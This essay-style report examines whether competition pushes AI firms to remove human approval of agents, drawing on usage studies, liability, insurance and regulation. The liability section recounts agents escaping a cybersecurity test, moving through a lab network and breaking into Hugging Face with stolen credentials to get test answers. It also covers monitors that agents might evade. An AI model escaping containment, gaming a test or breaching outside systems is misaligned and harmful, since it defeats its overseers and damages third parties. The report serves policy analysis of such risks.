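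## What AI companies have sold and what their customers use

AI companies and their customers have already decided which approvals to keep and which products to combine. Their choices are evidence about what competition rewards, but most are relevant to only one or two of the four changes in the travel example. For example, a company can merge two products and still leave every purchase to the user.

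### How OpenAI combined two agents

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI offered two agents. Operator could click, scroll and type on websites but couldn't produce a detailed analysis. Deep research read many sources and wrote reports but couldn't use pages that required a login. In July, OpenAI merged them into ChatGPT agent and said it would close Operator's site within weeks.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that many of the requests people gave Operator were better suited to deep research. Customers had to choose between the two products themselves, and they often chose the wrong one. This reason for merging the products has little to do with the cost of models. An automatic router could have corrected customers' mistakes, but it wouldn't have helped with a job that needed both products, such as finding a recipe and then buying the ingredients.

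The merger made some of the four changes and not others.

| Change | ChatGPT agent at its launch |
|---|---|
| Shared model | One new model combined the strengths of both products |
| Shared workflow and memory | A virtual computer kept the context of a task as the agent moved between tools |
| Less human approval | The agent asked before making a purchase, needed supervision to send email and refused to make bank transfers |
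| Standing goal | The user set each task, but could schedule a finished task to recur |

On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online, the merged agent scored 68.9%, 17.4 percentage points more than deep research. This is a good result for merging, because finding information was deep research's speciality. But OpenAI had also trained a new model for the merged agent and given it more tools, so the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from merging.

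OpenAI kept deep research, the narrower service, as an option inside ChatGPT for people who wanted a longer, more detailed answer and didn't mind waiting. OpenAI also expected to keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required from users, to make it more useful while keeping it safe. That suggests it thought at least some of the approvals made the agent less useful and hoped to reduce them.

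### One model behind several products

Anthropic sells the same models through several products, including chat, Cowork (an agent for longer tasks) and Claude Code (a coding agent). In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated from 1 to 5 how much each conversation left to the model's judgment. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

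The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, so people worked with the same family of models in very different ways. The product may not have caused the difference, since someone who wants to hand over a whole job already has a reason to open Claude Code.

Companies that build their own agents also tend to start from a general model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of these teams, 17 used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 did no fine-tuning or other extra training. Some teams had found that a fine-tuned model needed expensive retraining whenever the underlying model changed. They also said that running a frontier model cost very little compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved.

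Teams that barely notice the price of a general model have little to gain from a cheaper specialised one, which weakens the case for specialised models. But half the teams combined several models, as did 59% of the 22 survey respondents who answered that question. Some sent easy subtasks to smaller models, and some paired a chemistry model with a general one. Others kept an old model running because a newer one had broken their workflow, so a system with two models does not necessarily include a specialised one.

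Specialised models were more common where speed mattered. Four of the 20 teams had a strict limit on response time, and three of those four had fine-tuned their models. Four teams are too few to establish a pattern, but Gwern's argument against human approval is also strongest when responses must be fast. The need for speed that removes people from a decision may therefore also favour a narrower system.

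### Short runs in fixed workflows

Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied took few steps before a person intervened. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each task on its own, but people chose the tasks and their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

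These systems have a shared workflow, keep people involved and have no standing goal. The teams told Pan and colleagues that they chose less capable agents in return for more control, because reliability was their biggest problem. Some agents could only read data. One of these wrote reports about software faults and left the repairs to engineers.

The argument from speed applied only weakly to most of them. Two thirds of the survey respondents who answered could wait minutes or longer for a result, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams could run their agents in the background, in some cases overnight. Teams said even agents that took minutes were about ten times faster than people. An agent that fast can wait for a reviewer and still save time. The advantage is smaller once rivals have agents too, because a company then has to compare its reviewed agent with a competitor's unreviewed one.

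The figures are also imprecise. Even if the 60 respondents were a random sample, the true share behind the 68% could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues found many respondents through professional networks and events for agent developers. The survey also leaves out companies that tried an agent and gave up. Of the respondents who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human work, 83% preferred the agent, but people who have just put one into service are likely to say they prefer it.

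### Anthropic reverses its default

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median run under that rule, measured from when Claude started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest runs grew quickly between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45.

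As people gained experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without any approvals. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people learning to step in when something goes wrong instead of checking every action. That is plausible, but people don't always interrupt to keep control. In 17% of cases, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

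In August 2026, Anthropic reversed the default for individual subscribers and small teams. In the new auto mode, a second AI system checks each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks those it considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that people had largely stopped reading the requests, since they approved 97% of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at one point a request to run an obviously dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. From the published totals, the results divide like this:

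| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the travel company's manager caught only 13.6% of bad bookings instead of 70%, a $5 review would save money only if a mistake cost more than about $3,700, up from $714.

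Keeping both checks would have helped very little, because the testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Catching one in twenty of the remaining mistakes rarely justifies an interruption at every step. However, the experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Willison agrees that repeated approval requests wear people out and that auto mode is better than asking them to approve everything, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about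 attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads.

Under the new default, people no longer approve each action but keep more of a role elsewhere. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to act. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems, and auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro run Claude Code in auto mode, and their engineers review the finished code. This arrangement combines the single final check that Demirer and colleagues describe with automatic limits of the kind Knight Capital lacked.

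Large companies were slower to switch. At the August launch, auto mode remained optional for enterprise customers so that their administrators had time to review it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individuals and teams.

### When agents wait for people

Anthropic's own staff use agents for nearly everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Removing that wait would therefore make the average session five times as fast.

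The study seems to support Gwern strongly, but Hochstein (2026) objects in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that it never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent earns no salary and uses hardly any computing power. If an employee runs five agents and each waits 80% of the time, an average of one is working at any moment, which may be as much as the employee can usefully direct.

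The time people spend on supervision is better evidence of pressure, because the company pays for it. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of their Claude sessions spent on this kind of management rose from 10% to 22%. These employees had stopped checking all of the work but had not handed it over completely.

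Anthropic makes the agents, and one of its employees described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything", so its customers may be more typical employers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. This fits the theories in which companies gain by automating several connected tasks at once. But a company can reorganise its jobs around a set of bounded services just as well as around one agent.

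### Do agents pursue tasks or goals?

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims that "agentic" products organise task-focused work and don't pursue goals of their own. It cites a February 2024 article about systems with several components. That article predates most of the agents now on sale, and the later studies support the claim better.

In most of the uses they describe, an agent completes a defined task, such as fixing a fault, writing a report or booking a table, and a person decides what comes next. In a sample of nearly a million actions that customers' software took using Claude, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of actions in complex work, compared with 87% in the simplest work. Claude classified the actions, and it couldn't see any later review in a customer's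 system.

High levels of automation don't count against Drexler either. Anthropic found in 2025 that 77% of business use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, followed an automated pattern, compared with about 50% of use on its consumer site. But Anthropic's index counts even a typical bounded task, such as translating a document, as automation if the user simply takes the result.

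Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of the index that the automated share of API use had dropped sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may be weak evidence that companies wanted to take work back from AI. On the consumer site, collaborative use rose only slightly, from 52% in November to 53% in February.

The March index also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to refine the work with it. This is compatible with the finding that experienced Claude Code users manually approve fewer actions, because the two groups used different products and the studies measured different things. A programmer can let an agent run every command without asking and still spend an hour revising the design with it.

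Some uses do look like standing goals. The groups of actions that Anthropic rated as most autonomous included regularly checking the health of computer systems, trading cryptocurrency for profit, and watching an inbox for urgent messages. None of these jobs has a natural end. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or part of a simulation. Anthropic also reported that automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled as a share of API use between November 2025 and February 2026, though this category includes systems that only propose investments to a trader or report on market conditions.

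Most of these systems resemble the program that looks for cheaper hotels every morning. They have a lasting purpose but do only one kind of work. A program that watches a server doesn't need a plan to acquire more servers, and a ChatGPT agent that produces a new sales report every Monday is similarly limited. Drexler could fairly call each of them a service that runs repeatedly. Nuro's overnight agents are a little closer to a unified agent because they keep trying to improve scores on a test, but they hand their work to an engineer in the morning.

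A few people want more than this. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, describes asking Cowork to make a searchable archive of nearly ten years of his newsletter. Cowork joined steps that Claude could previously do only one at a time, and finished in under an hour. Clark then planned to build "lieutenant agents" that would assign work to other agents while he slept, and he expected agents to act increasingly on a general impression of his personality and goals. That would combine all four changes. But Clark is an enthusiast at a company that sells agents, and the archive was a bounded task.

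Drexler's description therefore fits most of the use that these studies could observe, but the studies would have had trouble detecting exceptions. Anthropic analyses API use one action at a time and has no reliable way to connect a customer's separate requests. An agent that spent a year trying to increase a company's profits would appear in the data as thousands of ordinary searches, emails and edits. The studies of Claude Code can follow a whole session, but nearly all of the work they cover is programming.

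### What sales and usage can't settle

A customer who uses a merged product hasn't necessarily chosen it over separate ones. OpenAI included ChatGPT agent in existing subscriptions, with 400 messages a month on the most expensive individual plan and 40 on other paid plans, so subscribers didn't have to decide what the agent was worth by itself. A seller can also benefit from merging services that would work equally well separately, because a company that has connected its email, calendars and files to one agent would have to repeat much of that work to move to a competitor.

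Prices can also make usage a misleading measure of what customers want. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation that the automatic checks use. The amounts are small, but the change makes it slightly cheaper to work without human approval. On a larger scale, a company with patient investors could sell agents below cost for years to win customers. High usage would then show demand at that price, and some customers might return to simpler services if the price rose.

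Defaults also affect how much users' choices reveal about their preferences. Before August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve commands by default. Even so, 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or told the program not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off. This is fairly good evidence that programmers disliked the requests. Staying in auto mode now is weaker evidence of a preference, because users may never have looked at the setting.

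Much of the usage data comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Anthropic also has an interest in making agents look safe. Pan and colleagues are more independent, although some work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their sample is far smaller than Anthropic's.

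The hardest problem is telling a lasting preference for bounded agents from a temporary limit. If a company stops its agent after ten steps because the agent often fails on the eleventh, the limit will rise as models improve. Anthropic says this has already happened among its own engineers. An earlier study there found that the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed a person rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. The agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since far surpassed.

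Even then, people were giving agents less freedom than the agents could probably have handled. The longest Claude Code runs grew steadily across several model releases instead of jumping with each one, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users were coming to trust abilities the models already had. If that is right, usage figures from any one year will understate how much people eventually delegate.

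Pan and colleagues think that human involvement could last as a deliberate choice, and their interviews give some reason to believe it. But a survey can't show whether a company checks an agent's work because it expects errors or because it wants to make the decisions itself. Rejected plans may be a better guide. Claude Code users turn down 39% of plans. Some of those are presumably mistakes, and better models will make fewer of them. Others may be good plans for something the user didn't want, or wanted done differently. If people still reject a large share of plans once agents rarely make mistakes, that would be good evidence that they want to keep choosing.

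## Whether law and agreements can change what competition rewards

A customer who rejects an agent's plan is protecting their own interests, but usually nobody consults the other people the plan might harm. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. As with the travel company and its travellers, a company that pays for only part of the harm its agent may cause will drop human approval too early.

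Suppose a software company's agent changes its clients' payment systems. A bad change causes a $1 million loss. The company pays a tenth of this and the public bears the rest. Having an engineer review a change costs $500 and catches 70% of bad changes. Under the earlier approval rule, the review benefits society if more than about 0.07% of changes are bad, but it benefits the company only if more than about 0.7% are.

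| Bad changes | Review saves everyone | Review saves the company | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7,000 | $700 | Keeps the review |
| 0.5% | $3,500 | $350 | Drops it too early |
| 0.1% | $700 | $70 | Drops it too early |
| 0.05% | $350 | $35 | Drops it, rightly |

At an error rate of 0.5%, dropping the review gains the company $150 per change and costs everyone else $3,150. A better model can increase the harm. When 1% of changes are bad and an engineer reviews them, the expected loss is $3,000 per change. If a new model halves the error rate and the company drops the review, the expected loss rises to $5,000.

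Some owners would keep the review anyway, because they don't want to hurt people. If all their rivals do the same, each company can add $500 to its price and lose few customers. But suppose one rival drops the review, charges $500 less, and takes 400 of the cautious company's 1,000 jobs a year. At a profit of $2,000 per job, the cautious company loses $800,000 a year. Its caution also protects fewer people, because those 400 jobs now go ahead without a review. A law requiring both companies to do the review would cost the cautious one much less, so it might sincerely lobby for that law even if it couldn't afford to be the only one doing the review.

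### Liability and the Hugging Face break-in

Courts can make a company pay more than a tenth of the loss. A negligence rule makes it pay if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. If the software company had to pay the full $1 million every time, the second and third columns of the table would be identical, and the company would keep the review whenever doing so benefited society.

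California's lawsuit against OpenAI is testing how far existing law reaches. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, they exploited an unknown flaw in a service, then moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they found one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved and that they accessed five customer datasets.

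The state sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. It also makes the externality argument that businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

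*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Other labs have disclosed similar escapes. But the externality argument would predict a common failing if competition leads every lab to spend too little on containment. American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios, though hardly any of their competitors carried them.

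The penalties are harder to assess. California is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, and in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

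Even a complete victory for California wouldn't clearly favour bounded services. The agents broke into another company to do well on a test, which is a task with a definite end. A victory would make poor containment more expensive for both task-focused and unified agents. Narrow services that need no internet access would benefit somewhat, because they are easier to contain.

### What insurers will cover

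A company's assets also limit how much it can lose through liability. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether its agent causes $50 million of damage or $5 billion. Compulsory insurance could raise this limit, and insurers could charge more for agents that work without supervision.

Insurance premiums would reflect only the losses the software company is legally liable for. If it were liable for the full $1 million, an insurer would expect to pay $5,000 for each unreviewed change at a 0.5% error rate and $1,500 for each reviewed one. The insurer could therefore offer a discount of up to $3,500 for reviewing a change, which would easily cover the $500 review. But if the company were liable for only a tenth of the loss, the discount would shrink to at most $350, and the company would still drop the review.

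Many insurers are trying to avoid the risk altogether. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from parts of a company's general liability policy. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes.

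A company without insurance cover has a stronger reason to be careful, provided it knows it has none and has enough money to lose. But these clauses exclude all generative AI. They apply to a translation service that produces a defamatory sentence just as they do to an autonomous agent, so they do little to make bounded systems more attractive.

Cyber insurers have mostly kept their cover and clarified its wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains why agents are hard for them to cover. An agent given access to a company's network to repair security flaws might exploit one and expose private data. There would be no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access, which traditional policies usually require. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. Some are discussing an exclusion for agents that make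 a costly decision while working as designed. That would penalise autonomy directly, because the exclusion wouldn't apply if the agent made the same mistake in a plan that a person had to carry out.

Insurers that do price the risk may prefer automatic checks to human reviewers. Harbor, a start-up described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. Automatic checks caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment, so an insurer could reasonably offer a discount for automatic checks and none for human review. Insurance could therefore make agents safer while speeding up the removal of human approval.

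### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act directly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also includes a warning about people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. A company that breaches such duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

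The duty depends on what a system does and hardly at all on how general it is. Hiring and credit scoring are listed as high-risk uses, so the duty applies to a narrow program that ranks job applicants. It probably doesn't apply to a general agent with a company credit card and a standing goal that books flights. The Act also rarely requires a person to approve each action. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In most other cases, a person who watches and can intervene may be enough. Ngo's objection to nominal human control applies here too, because requiring a stop button doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when to press it.

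Companies also have longer to prepare than the Act first gave them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties. Those for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, moved to August 2, 2028. Anthropic's engineers gave Claude Code much more freedom within six months, so a sixteen-month delay gives companies plenty of time to build their work around agents that nobody checks.

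### Bengio's Scientist AI

Liability and oversight duties leave developers free to build agents, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to give them an alternative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, giving more weight to simple theories that fit well. The other averages over those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is correct. The system keeps no memory from one query to the next.

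The design treats agency as having three ingredients: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the plan as pursuing intelligence while limiting the other two. This goes further than Karnofsky's tool, which still searches for the best action. A Scientist AI estimates how likely an outcome is and doesn't prefer one outcome to another.

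Bengio and colleagues claim that this needn't make predictions worse. They expect the system to be much easier to interpret than one large network trained as a whole, to predict at least as well, and to become both safer and more accurate with more computation. It could also suggest which experiment would reduce uncertainty most, giving it part of the advantage that Gwern attributed to agents. But they admit that their methods have so far worked only on short theories in particular fields, and that nobody has shown that the methods can scale up. Their comparison also covers only predictions, so a customer who wants the experiment run or the flight booked still needs a person or agent to do it.

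They therefore propose a second use, as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is above some threshold. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might get around it. If checking an action took as much computation as choosing it, the company's computing bill would double. The company might easily afford that when handling a $1 million contract, but find it far too expensive for sorting receipts.

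One objection is that a competitor would turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could do this by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, and including the results in the next question. They also accept that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can solve this. They hope that a safe way to get most of the benefits would make countries more willing to agree. This is plausible, but the design still can't overcome the competitive pressure without such an agreement.

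Bengio's group has since moved towards adding agency to its predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that training for accuracy penalises coordinated deception, and that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agentic system. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio now thinks the honest predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. If so, developers could offer customers who want action an alternative to today's agents, instead of asking them to do without agents. Wiblin also reports critics' objection that Scientist AI may arrive too late because frontier AI is advancing so quickly and is so expensive to match. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. That is less than half of what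 OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.

### Aguirre's case for tools

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes using law to make it unattractive to combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one AI system, which Aguirre considers the most dangerous combination. A system strong in only one or two of these properties can be a useful tool. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot can be general and intelligent while leaving action to people. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that are strong in all three, at least until someone can show how to control them.

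He argues that tools could bring most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science, so the sacrifice would be small. This is a prediction about tasks nobody has automated yet, and it would be wrong if much of the value came from long, varied projects, like those Carlsmith had in mind, that an agent could run more cheaply than people with tools.

Aguirre has two answers to the objection that competitors will add agency anyway. He would impose strict liability on advanced systems that combine the three properties, and exempt those that are demonstrably weak, narrow, passive or safe. In the software company's case, a unified agent's owner would be liable for the whole $1 million loss, while the owner of a narrow service might still be liable for a tenth. This rule would reward companies for keeping their systems bounded. But it might encourage them to describe a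 unified agent as a collection of services, so a court would have to look at how the parts worked together.

Aguirre also proposes a hard limit on computing power, of 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ per second to run one. Large data centres are much easier to find than a few lines of code that let a chatbot act. However, the limit on training restrains capability, and Barak argued that agency is easy to add once a capable model exists, so every permitted model could become an agent even if a government enforced the limit perfectly. Countries that rejected the limit could also sell agents abroad, so Aguirre's plan needs international agreement. Drexler likewise expected people to build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

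### Limits on capability

The leading companies' proposals are mostly about capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is the closest the plan comes to restraining autonomy, but it concerns only AI research, so a bank could still let an agent move money without anyone's approval.

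OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only when the safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggest setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that this would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection is a good one, because a limit on prediction alone could lead labs to train more capable agents on top of the same predictor.

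Limits on capability may also increase the pressure to remove human approval. If no lab is allowed to sell a stronger model, the company in the contract-drafting example has few ways to get ahead of a rival other than dropping the manager's check.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies shape regulation to keep out competitors. The charge deserves serious attention because compliance is often a fixed cost. A $10 million testing programme takes 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, and 10% if it earns $100 million. But a cautious company that feared being undercut would also ask for rules binding its rivals, so the request alone doesn't reveal the motive. The details of the rules are better evidence, since a 60-day wait would mostly slow the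 companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, while an expensive licence for every developer would mostly protect them.

### Benefits to outsiders

Outsiders can gain from autonomy as well as lose from it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If an unsupervised agent finds a drug sooner, patients may gain far more than the agent's owner. Suppose dropping the $500 review also brought outsiders $4,000 of benefit per change. At an error rate of 0.5%, society would then be $1,000 better off without the review, but a law that made the company pay for all the harm would lead it to keep the review, because it would not receive the outsiders' $4,000.

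This is the best economic argument for accepting the risks, but it works only if the benefits come from the lack of supervision. A drug trial takes years, so a day spent reviewing its design delays patients very little. Self-driving cars are a stronger case, since they can't wait for a person to approve each turn of the wheel, and about 40,000 people a year have recently died on American roads. These cars are also narrow systems, and both Aguirre and Bengio's team would allow them under suitable limits.

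Defence against other AI systems is harder to keep narrow. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and a defender that needed approval to block each intrusion could easily fall behind hundreds of agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to protect them from a rogue one. Such a defender would have to act without waiting for approval and run indefinitely, so it would need a standing goal. A government could limit it to blocking attacks and make its authority expire unless people renewed it, but officials might be reluctant to let that authority lapse while rival countries kept their own defenders running.
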